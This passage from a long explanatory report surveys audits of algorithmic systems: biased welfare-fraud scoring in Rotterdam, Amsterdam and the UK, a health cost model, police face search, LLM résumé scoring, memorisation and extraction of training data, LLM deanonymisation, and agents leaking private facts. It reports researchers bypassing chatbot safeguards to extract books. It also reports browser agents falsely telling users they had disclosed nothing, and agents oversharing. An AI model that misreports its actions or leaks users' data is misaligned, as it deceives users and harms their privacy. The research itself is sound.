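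Age had by far the most influence on the score, and young people scored worst, yet the model was trained on very little data about them. Only 52 of the roughly 13,000 people in the training data were under 27, whereas a representative sample would have had about 880.

The reporters could not tell whether the model was wrong more often about women or migrants than about others, because Rotterdam withheld the outcomes of past investigations. They could show that a mother with poor Dutch scored higher, but not how many such mothers had broken the rules. The city could have checked, and its developers had even written code to test whether some groups were overrepresented among high scorers, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it.

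Rotterdam accepted the main findings. It replied that its own later tests had given similar results, that it had changed the inputs four times without removing the bias, and that it had suspended the model in 2021 for this reason. *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the city's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, adds that the city has given up on a replacement because it could not rule out discrimination. The entry also states that the model did not process age, but the model file and the city's internal evaluations contradict this and are better evidence than a description written for the public.

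### Amsterdam's Smart Check

A more careful city might do better than Rotterdam. Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019, aiming to investigate fewer welfare applicants and find more errors among those it did investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city consulted experts, commissioned the firm Deloitte, assessed the model's effect on human rights and tested it for bias, which was nearly everything that guides to responsible AI recommend.

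Smart Check scored applications on 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid obvious proxies such as postcodes. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", a kind of model that shows how much each feature adds to a score, and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The model marked applications for investigation if they scored above 0.56.

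Before putting the model into use, the city tested it on about a year's worth of past applications and had staff re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The city also ran the same test on its caseworkers, which institutions rarely do. The caseworkers instead wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often.

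Lighthouse Reports later audited Smart Check too. Amsterdam could not legally release data on individuals, so it ran the reporters' tests itself and returned the totals. The original model's results depend heavily on which measure is used.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
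| Share of sound applications flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and on Dutch applicants by the last. Based on the totals, 60% of the non-Dutch applications in the data deserved investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. When base rates differ like this, an imperfect model cannot satisfy every fairness criterion. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted needless investigations to fall equally on both groups.

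To close the gap, the developers retrained the model with less weight on past applications from non-Western nationals that had deserved investigation and more weight on their sound applications. They did the opposite for Western nationals. The retrained model wrongly flagged both groups at nearly the same rate, and in the city's internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

In March 2022, a council of 15 welfare recipients and advocates that the city had consulted asked the city to stop. They argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was disproportionate. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who advised the city, warned that a model balanced by nationality could still be unfair to groups such as migrant women, or migrant women in certain districts. Lighthouse Reports found that the original model wrongly flagged full-time parents more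 often than other people, and that the reweighting widened that gap.

In the summer of 2023, the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were no more likely to be right. It was also biased again, this time in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

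The model flagged too many people because its threshold suited the training data, in which more than half the cases had deserved investigation. In practice, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, so the threshold was too low for real applicants. Lighthouse Reports thought that raising it would have solved this problem, but found the reversed bias harder to explain. Chance may partly explain that bias. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, which is 22% more. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least that large would occur about 15% of the time.

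In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot, although the project manager had wanted another 12 months of testing. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

One fair defence of Amsterdam's conduct is that the process worked. The city decided beforehand what the model had to achieve, measured its performance, and stopped when it fell short. Few agencies could make that defence. The Dutch childcare model, by contrast, ran for years before anyone outside the tax administration examined it.

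Stopping Smart Check did not remove the bias from Amsterdam's welfare office, because applications went back to caseworkers, whose own bias the city had measured but not systematically tried to correct. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the system, finds the decision difficult for that reason. De Zwart thinks the city should never have tried to predict its citizens' behaviour from past data. On this evidence, careful design was not enough to produce a fair or useful model, but it did allow the city to find that out within a few months.

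None of this appears in the official register. The city's entry there, Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, lists the model as out of use. But the entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, still gives more equal treatment and better selection than staff achieve as advantages, although the pilot confirmed neither.

### The UK's test on Universal Credit

A much larger agency is now running a similar test. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing a model to select Universal Credit claims for review. Universal Credit is the country's main working-age benefit. The department says staff will make all the decisions. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that these reviews check whether someone is getting too much, too little or the right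 amount.

The policy is new. Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024) reproduces a minister's answer to parliament in December 2024 that the department did not use algorithmic risk scores to select these reviews. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals officials had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and it included no rates. A case review is not formally a fraud investigation, so the answer is consistent with the November test, but it does not show whom the department's models pick out.

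The department's detailed published fairness figures cover an older model, which looks for fraud in requests for advances, the money people can ask for while they wait for their first payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares groups on how often the model refers them to staff and how often staff then refuse the advance, which counts as a correct referral. The figures below compare each age group with people aged 35 to 44, and non-UK nationals with UK nationals.

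| Group | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |

The model refers people under 35 more often, and those referrals are correct more often, so the higher rate seems to reflect a real difference in risk. The higher rate for people aged 55 to 65 is harder to justify. They are referred nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but their referrals are correct little more than half as often. If 40% of referrals in the 35 to 44 group were correct, an applicant aged 55 to 65 would be about 3.6 times as likely as one in that group to be referred needlessly.

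Whether the model treats non-UK nationals fairly depends on the measure. Referrals are about equally likely to be correct for non-UK nationals and UK nationals, so the model seems fair if precision is the main concern. But the share of the whole group wrongly flagged, which is the measure Amsterdam used, is more than twice as high for non-UK nationals. The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, examined confidential material and was satisfied that the model does not use nationality, or anything similar, as a risk factor (IMA, 2026). A gap this size could still arise through proxies.

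The department saw "minimal concerns of discrimination" and decided to keep the model running, but promised to retrain it. A wrong referral does little harm, because people whose advances staff approved after a referral typically waited one extra day. The evaluation is better designed than either Dutch city's in one respect, because the department mixes randomly chosen requests with the high-risk ones. Staff are not told which requests came from the model, so the score cannot influence them. They found fraud 2.9 times as often in the high-risk requests as in the random sample.

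The largest gap in the analysis is that the department could not test for race or sex, because too few of the people referred had answered its optional equality questions. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes Amnesty International's complaint that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that internal analyses of several pilot models also found disparities by age, nationality and other traits. Only the department can currently check whether the new model shares these disparities.

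### Patients whom a cost model passed over

Auditors of welfare models mainly look for people who were wrongly flagged. In health care, a model can harm people by failing to select them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that a large US hospital used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. It used the scores and medical records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients to compare the software's predictions with how ill the patients were.

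At the score that automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help. The software did not use race as an input, and it predicted the cost of future care, as its developer had trained it to do. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Using cost as a proxy for health therefore made patients who had received too little treatment look healthy.

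Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost and 27% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The developer repeated the analysis on its own national data and worked with the researchers on a score that combined health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. A cost model would suit an insurer that only wanted to forecast its spending, but using the forecast to decide who needed care caused the harm.

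The study's data are from 2013 to 2015, so it is now of limited use for judging current products, but its influence has lasted longer. Within days of publication, state regulators in New York wrote to the developer's parent company, UnitedHealth. In 2024 a federal rule on discrimination in health care gave hospitals and insurers until May 2025 to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce bias in the tools they use for decisions about patients. The original finding required both a commercial system's scores and independent records of what it should have been predicting, and few researchers have since had both.

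### Police face searches

Auditors of face recognition can check outcomes more easily, because they can use photos of people whose identity they know. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the software that British police use to search the Police National Database. The laboratory took 3,914 photos of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, and searched for matches among about 180,000 police custody photos. It added a custody-style photo of the volunteer to the collection for only some of the searches.

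When the volunteer was in the collection, the software put the right photo first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. It also made errors when the volunteer was absent. Police can set how similar a face must be before the software returns it. A false positive here is a search that returns someone when the person searched for is not in the collection.

| Group | False positives at threshold 0.8 | False positives at threshold 0.9 | Correct identifications at threshold 0.9 |
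|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 0% | 87% |

The average for Black volunteers combines very different false positive rates of 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. The test included only 60 Black women, with about ten photos each, so a few who happened to resemble someone in the collection may account for much of the women's rate. The rate for white volunteers is so close to zero that dividing the other rates by it would give a meaninglessly large ratio.

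Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false positive, but the software then missed about 8% of the people who were in the collection, and more Black people than white or Asian people. The rates would also be different in real searches. The national database has about 19 million photos, roughly a hundred times as many as the test, so chance resemblances are far more likely, and security camera images are usually much worse than the volunteers' photos.

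As the laboratory points out, a false positive usually endangers someone whose custody photo is already in the database and who appears on a list of candidates, rather than the person police are looking for. A false match of this kind led Detroit police to arrest Robert Williams, though his picture came from a driving licence.

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) stresses that trained staff must check each candidate match by eye and look for other evidence before anyone acts. After the test, the Home Office bought a new algorithm that can run at settings with no significant difference between groups, and planned to start testing it in police work in early 2026. It also asked the police inspectorate to investigate, and police reissued their training and guidance. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the vendor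 had already released several newer versions and that these greatly reduced the bias.

Police had known about the problem for some time. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police leaders raised the threshold to reduce the bias, then reversed the decision after forces complained that they were getting fewer suspects. The share of searches that produced a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%. The complaint had some merit, since some of the lost matches must have been correct. But in the laboratory's test the stricter threshold lost only about 8% of correct identifications, so either many of the lost matches were wrong or the software performs much worse on real images than on the test photos. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, had not heard about the bias until shortly before publication, which its *Statement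 on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls disappointing.

Careful tests of the same software can also produce different results. Essex Police commissioned two studies of the live facial recognition system it uses to scan crowds. Its *LFR understanding the results* (2026) explains that Cambridge researchers found a statistically significant disparity between groups, while the National Physical Laboratory did not.

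### Language models that rank job applicants

Employers rarely let outsiders examine their hiring software, so most audits send in invented applicants. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had five language models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names suggesting a sex and a race. Because the names were random, any consistent difference in scores had to come from the names. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications and Black men lower than others. At a typical cut-off, these differences would change an applicant's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points.

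*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) got a different result with a more realistic task. Several models showed little bias when given plain instructions not to discriminate. When the instructions also included details from real companies' careers pages and told the models to be very selective, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of women over men and Black applicants over white ones. The two studies agree about sex but not about race. An employer who tests a model with one set of instructions therefore cannot assume that it will behave the same way with another. Developers have also released many newer models since the study.

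Neither study looked at decisions about real people. A lawsuit may eventually provide evidence about such decisions. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday, a large supplier of personnel systems, and was turned down every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. He sued the company in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

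*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a company that supplies screening software can be liable for discrimination when employers do the hiring. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, let Mobley argue that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to go forward as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over can join. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue. The company denies that its products discriminate and says that its customers make the hiring decisions.

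The 2025 order held only that the applicants had enough in common to proceed together, and left open whether the software disadvantaged anyone. Workday can ask the court to reconsider that ruling once both sides have exchanged evidence. The exchange could matter more to researchers than the verdict, because it may force disclosure of the kind of records that Lighthouse Reports spent two years trying to get from governments.

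### What a gap in flags leaves open

The systems that outsiders have examined closely are not typical. Rotterdam cooperated when dozens of other cities would not, and Amsterdam was proud of its work. Agencies with something to hide have good reason to refuse outside scrutiny. Even Amsterdam was not fully open, since reporters had to trust totals that the city produced, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

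Outcomes are also hard to interpret because an agency that investigates only flagged claims can calculate its precision but not its false positive rate, since it does not know how many unflagged claims were correct. Rotterdam's training data combined random checks with anonymous tips and investigations targeting particular groups, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. The UK's random sample is better, but it still depends on staff correctly identifying fraudulent requests.

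A difference in how often a system flags two groups does not by itself show wrongful treatment, because the group flagged twice as often may make twice as many errors. Equal rates can also be misleading if one group makes fewer errors but is investigated just as often. The consequences of a wrongful flag also vary, from a day's delay to a stranger searching the bathroom. To learn how Rotterdam's investigations affected people, reporters had to find those who had been investigated. One was Imane, a Moroccan-born mother of two whom the city investigated repeatedly although she had done nothing wrong. She told them that this had damaged her health.

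## Laboratory tests: what models reveal about people

Auditors often cannot find out whether a flag was wrong. Testing language models for privacy breaches is easier, because researchers know in advance which phone numbers were in the training data, or which facts an assistant should keep from an employer, and can count how many the model reveals.

A model can repeat its training data, work out facts that nobody stated, or pass a fact to the wrong recipient. When it acts as an agent, it can also disclose more information than the task needs. Some tests imitate a person trying hard to extract data, which would be misuse outside a laboratory. They are still relevant to unintended harm because neither the developer who trained the model nor the organisation that published the text meant to expose anyone.

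### Text that models memorise

A model can predict most of a sentence from general patterns of language, but it can get the last digits of a stranger's phone number right only by memorising them. Each copy of a text in the training data changes the model's weights slightly, so a page that appears on a hundred websites pushes them the same way a hundred times. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier studies extracted more text from larger models, and more of the text that was repeated in training. *Hubble* (2025) planted passages in training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and showed that a model memorises a passage less when the training set contains more other text.

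In 2021 Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of exact passages of training data from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. Nasr and colleagues did the same to ChatGPT in 2023, despite its safeguards. Because a short match might be a coincidence, they counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 38 words, as Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recount in *Extracting books from production language models*.

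Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often such guesses happen. They gave OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data. The model correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.5% of them, and for about 1.8% of comparable passages it had never seen. Roughly a quarter of the apparent recall was therefore just predictable text.

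To test whether a model has memorised a single passage, Cooper and colleagues calculate how likely the model is to produce it and compare that with the likelihoods for unseen passages, called controls. With 999 controls and a tolerated false positive rate of 1%, a passage counts as memorised only if it scores above the tenth-highest control. The test depends on how closely the controls resemble the passage, and a passage that fails may still be stored in the model's weights.

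A passage can also pass the test for memorisation without posing any practical risk. For books and Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, the probability threshold was as low as 10⁻²⁷, so the model may have memorised a paragraph that nobody would ever see it write. Cooper and colleagues therefore want to call text "extractable" only if the model is nearly certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

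Commercial models can still reproduce large amounts of text from books. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to recover 13 books from four models, counting only near-exact runs of at least 100 words. Their best attempts at the first Harry Potter novel recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but not those of the other two. Most of their other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less.

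Famous novels are easy to extract from a model because copies of them are all over the internet, and Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that another model was known to have memorised. Their results show that safeguards on a commercial product can fail, but give little indication of how often a chatbot repeats a private person's address.

The tests on personal data mostly use older, open models. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) took 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the training data of the model Pythia. Given the text that came before each one, the largest version they tested repeated 13.6% of them (about 66) exactly, and the smallest repeated 2.7%. Anyone who already has the preceding text probably has the document too, so the test is a better measure of how much personal data the model has memorized than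 of the danger this poses.

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes a test of the open model GPT-J-6B. Across 5,000 nearly empty prompts, the model produced an average of 374 different email addresses that appear in its training data, which included emails from the energy company Enron. The researchers had to check each address against the data because models usually generate plausible but false addresses when the text calls for one. Even a real address may not have been memorised, since a model given a person's name and employer may assemble it from the usual pattern. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) therefore reserves one category of memorisation for data that appear after a generic request with no details about the person.

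These results help assess the risk from the spreadsheet of flood victims that a contractor pasted into ChatGPT. If OpenAI had trained a model on it, the model could have stored some rows. But the model would be much less likely to reproduce a spreadsheet that appeared once in a vast training set than the address of an Enron manager who appears in hundreds of emails. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says that Google tested Gemma 3, its open model, and saw no personal information in the outputs it classed as memorised. But a developer's own test with a detection limit cannot rule out rare cases.

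Developers can remove duplicates from the training data, but this doesn't protect a phone number that appears only once. They can also filter the output to block every exact copy. However, Ippolito and colleagues showed in 2022 that slightly different requests would get altered copies past such a filter, as *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) recounts. Altered copies are common even when nobody asks for them, and in the Gemma 3 test they outnumbered exact ones by roughly 24 to 1.

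The strongest defence is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Adding or removing a record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of *e*^ε, where ε (epsilon) is a parameter the developer sets. The factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1 and about 7.4 when ε is 2. Developers achieve this by capping how much each record can change the weights and adding random noise. When it was released, Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) was the largest open model trained this way from the start. Tests detected no memorisation in it, but it was less useful than models trained normally.

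Differential privacy's guarantee applies to each record separately, but a person may appear in many records. If ε is 0.1 and fifty records mention Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the bound for all of them together is *e*⁵, or about 148, which guarantees almost nothing. Differential privacy also cannot stop a model from drawing conclusions about text that a user gives it.

### Working out who wrote something

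Suppose a woman posts on a forum under a made-up name and, over a few months, mentions a late tram, night shifts at a hospital and a daughter who has just started school. She never states her city, job or age, but a language model can estimate all three because so many other people have written openly about similar lives. This is another case of a data externality. If the forum has 89,000 members and each of five such clues independently fits one member in ten, on average fewer than one member would fit all five by chance.

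Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models could infer people's location, occupation and income from ordinary text with high accuracy. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could also identify the author by name. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn profiles. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers, they gave a summary of each user's posts to an agent that could search the web.

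The agent named 226 of the 338 people correctly (67% recall) and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave up on the rest. Of the names it gave, 90% were correct (precision). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. A skilled investigator could have followed the same clues, but might have needed hours for each person.

Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on real interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, which Anthropic had published with some identifying details removed. The agent tried to identify 33 of the scientists and named 11. The researchers judged nine of those names to be right, though they could not fully confirm this. Anyone who runs such an agent intends to identify people, but Anthropic exposed its participants unintentionally, because its redaction was no longer good enough.

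For larger tests, Lermen and colleagues built a system that summarises each account, searches for similar ones and has a language model compare the best candidates. They set it to answer only when it was confident enough for 99% of its answers to be right. They compared it with a baseline adapted from an older method that linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews.

| Task | Accounts searched | Recall at 99% precision | Baseline |
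|---|---|---|---|
| Match LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | About 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Match a Reddit user's posts in different film forums | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Match a Reddit user's posts from before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | About a third | Near 0% |

The film test was hard because the system received only opinions about films, and about half the users had mentioned just one film in both places. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for those users and 48.1% for users who had mentioned ten or more films in both places.

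Lermen and colleagues warn that their recall figures may be too high, because people who link their accounts openly may be less careful than those who hide. They expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over better to people who hide. The results in the table also assume that everyone the system looks for has an account to find. In most real searches, fewer people would have one, so precision would be lower. Suppose a system finds 45% of the people who have a matching account, matches another 0.5% of them wrongly, and names someone for 0.5% of the people who have none. If everyone has an account, 99% of its answers are right. If one person in a hundred does, only 47% are right.

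A system can stay precise when correct answers are rare by answering less often. In the Reddit test with the one-year gap, a simpler version kept its precision at 90% even when only one search in 10,000 had a correct answer, and it still found about 9% of the people who could be found.

Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms limit bulk downloads and that AI companies monitor for such searches, but they tested neither measure. They are pessimistic about monitoring because each step looks like ordinary summarising or searching. Organisations could remove more clues by having a language model rewrite documents before release, although other researchers have found that the remaining details still reveal a good deal.

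### When a fact meant for a doctor reaches an employer

Suppose Ruth uses an assistant that keeps notes about her between conversations. She asks it to help her write to her doctor about the side effects of an antidepressant, and it saves the drug and dose in its notes. A month later, she asks it to tell her supervisor that she can't work on Thursday morning. The assistant writes a message that gives the date, offers to swap shifts and explains that she is seeing her doctor about her antidepressant.

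Under contextual integrity, the subject, sender and type of information are the same in both messages, but the recipient has changed from a doctor to a supervisor, and medical confidence no longer applies. Ruth did not ask for the disclosure, and the assistant's developer did not want it. The model had been asked to explain an absence, and its notes contained a fact that looked relevant.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested how often models reveal personal facts in tasks where they should not. It used ten invented people, with an average of 147 facts each, and about 46 tasks per person, such as applying for a loan or writing to a landlord. The violation rate is the share of a person's facts that a model wrongly reveals at least once across five attempts at every task. Completeness is the share of necessary facts that the model includes. It is measured because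 a model that wrote nothing would have a violation rate of zero.

GPT-4o had the lowest violation rate, 15%, but included only 44% of the necessary facts. GPT-5 had a violation rate of 25% and included 57% of the necessary facts. Qwen-3 32B, an open Chinese model, had a violation rate of 69% and included 58%, so it leaked far more than GPT-5 but included almost no more of the necessary facts. The models usually picked the right subject but gave too much detail. In one message, a model gave a human resources benefits coordinator the case number of an employee's divorce.

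The 25% figure for GPT-5 is the share of a person's facts that the model wrongly revealed over many tasks, not the chance that a single message leaks something. The share was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40, and it reached 25.1% only when the researchers ran each task five times. Few people repeat their tasks like this, but many will use an assistant for years, and its memory will grow. When Mireshghallah and colleagues added more irrelevant facts to the memory, violations rose and completeness stayed the same.

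The labels came from a language model too. GPT-5 judged which facts were appropriate while playing three kinds of people, from very private to unconcerned about privacy, and the researchers scored only the cases on which all three agreed. This leaves out the disputed cases, where real users might object most. Users may also consider more than who receives the information. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) describes a study of 300 ChatGPT users in which safeguards such as anonymisation affected people's judgements more than the recipient's trustworthiness did.

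Instructions to be careful did not solve the problem, because the more strongly the prompt stressed privacy, the less GPT-5 revealed of everything, including what the recipient needed. Later training can make the problem worse, even when that training is unrelated to privacy. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how a model fine-tuned to be more helpful may start to volunteer sensitive facts from memory, such as mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

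*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found that real assistants do hold the kinds of facts used in invented profiles. The study analysed 179,057 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. About 21% of the conversations contained personal health data. More than 95% of the entries in ChatGPT's memory followed messages in which the user had not asked it to remember anything, and ChatGPT sometimes recorded passing symptoms as lasting diagnoses.

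Another language model did the classifying, and the donors were paid online workers, so the percentages may not hold for users in general. The study also shows only what ChatGPT stored. It did not check whether any message revealed a stored diagnosis to an employer.

### Agents that share more than the task needs

An agent with access to someone's email, calendar and notes has far more information than any one task requires. *Capable but Careless* reports a test of 15 such agents on 117 everyday tasks in which nobody tried to trick them. In one, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to send a colleague a status update based on a to-do list. The agent sent the colleague all 12 items, including ones about the vet, the plumber and a business contact outside the company.

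On average, the agents disclosed something inappropriate in 67.9% of tasks. Rates ranged from 13.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also the best at including what the recipient needed. A low rate can be misleading if an agent refuses many tasks. GPT-5.4 leaked in 18.8% of all tasks but refused 41.9% of them, so it leaked in about 32% of the tasks it attempted.

As the researchers warn, these rates are too high to serve as estimates of everyday leakage, because software generated the tasks and favoured those in which other models did the job but leaked something. The comparison between agents is more reliable, since they all faced the same tasks. The main test did not require agents to click through real applications. When Claude Opus 4.7 did so, it leaked in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced any output, a sample too small to show much more than that the problem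 persists.

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found lower rates in simulated offices. Each of its 125 tasks involved four facts that the recipient needed and four that the agent should withhold. Depending on the model, agents disclosed at least one of the sensitive facts in 16% to 51% of tasks. Models that passed on more of the necessary facts also tended to leak more, and agents leaked more in messages to superiors than in messages to subordinates. In the paper's example, an employee asks for a bigger computing budget, and the agent's email to the head of department mentions that staff play games while the system is down.

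Agents leak information most often in text they write for colleagues. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) reports that agents overshared most often in support tickets, and more often in comments and handover notes than in official records. When writing a ticket, an agent tends to retell everything it has seen, whereas a form has a field for each fact.

The tests in *Capable but Careless* also compared ways to reduce leakage, using three of the agents.

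| Defence | Tasks with a leak | Tasks with everything the recipient needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 63% |
| Instructions on what to share | 13–15% | 79–86% |
| Separate model that edits the output | 10% | 23% |

The separate model, which filtered the output, had no information about the task's purpose, so it removed necessary facts along with private ones. The instructions reduced leaks nearly as much and made the messages more useful. One version of the instructions had the agent name the recipient and what would be appropriate for that person before writing.

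This seems to contradict the results for GPT-5, where careful instructions reduced completeness, but the instructions were different. GPT-5 was told in general terms to share less, while the best instructions for the agents made them work out what the particular recipient should know. The models and tasks also differed, so it is not certain that the wording explains the result.

Data minimisation, giving the agent less information to begin with, can also help it do its job. *SPILLage* (2026) reports that removing irrelevant information beforehand raised web agents' success rate in tests by up to 17.9%. But someone has to decide in advance what is irrelevant. Where several agents work together, a check can instead examine each fact before one agent passes it to another. *Judging Before Propagation* (2026) reports that such a check cut the average number of private items reaching a compromised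 agent from 2.9 to 1.0. A closely related version kept 84% to 99% of the agents' usefulness. A compromised agent involves an attack, but the same check would also catch careless sharing.

None of these defences covers what an agent reveals by its actions. If it opens the registration page for a particular congregation, the website can infer the user's religion even if the agent types nothing private. *AgentTell* (2026) reports 4,663 test sessions in which browser agents leaked information. In 34.5% of them, the agent told the user afterwards that it had disclosed no personal details. A user who believes this has no reason to complain, so the leak will not appear in a count of privacy incidents.

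## Experiments with people: feeds, chatbots and human reviewers

Experiments with people can show whether a news feed or a chatbot changes how someone treats a political opponent or a friend. Laboratory tests can't show this, though they can count the private facts a model discloses. If researchers assign a system at random, the people who get it and the people who don't should differ at the outset only by chance, so a later gap too large for chance must come from the system. When people choose for themselves whether to use a system, those who use it might have differed from the rest all along.

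Most effects in these experiments are small. Researchers often report them in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers spread. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 SD moves a person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

### How a feed decides what comes first

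Social media platforms once showed posts in the order people wrote them. Most now use engagement ranking, which starts with the posts a user seems most likely to react to. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of reaction to each post, including reposts, replies and pauses of at least two minutes, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues describe in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023).

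The platform first gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. For each post, a model estimates the probability *p* of each reaction. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight *w*, which reflects how much it values that reaction, and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

The post with the highest score goes to the top. The user's behavior then becomes training data for the next round of predictions, creating another feedback loop.

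Suppose Ruth opens such a feed, and the platform weights a like at 1 and a reply at 10. Her cousin has posted a holiday photo, which she has a 20% chance of liking and a 1% chance of replying to, so it scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. A stranger has posted an insult about the party she votes for. She has a 2% chance of liking that post and a 6% chance of replying, so it scores 0.02 + 0.6 = 0.62. The feed shows the insult first, although Ruth would reply only to object and, if asked, would say she preferred the photo.

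Economists distinguish between people's revealed preferences (what they do) and their stated preferences (what they say they want). The two differ in feeds because people often react on impulse, and making them angry is a good way to get a reaction. Engagement is therefore a proxy target, like the recorded breaches that were used in place of actual breaches in North and South. Stated preferences are also imperfect, because people may give survey answers that sound respectable.

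In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feeds of 806 US Twitter users and the ten latest tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then judged all the tweets in random order. The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the unranked ones (by 0.47 standard deviations, or SD) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24 SD), and they left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17 SD). Users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall (0.06 SD), but they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 SD lower than the unranked political tweets.

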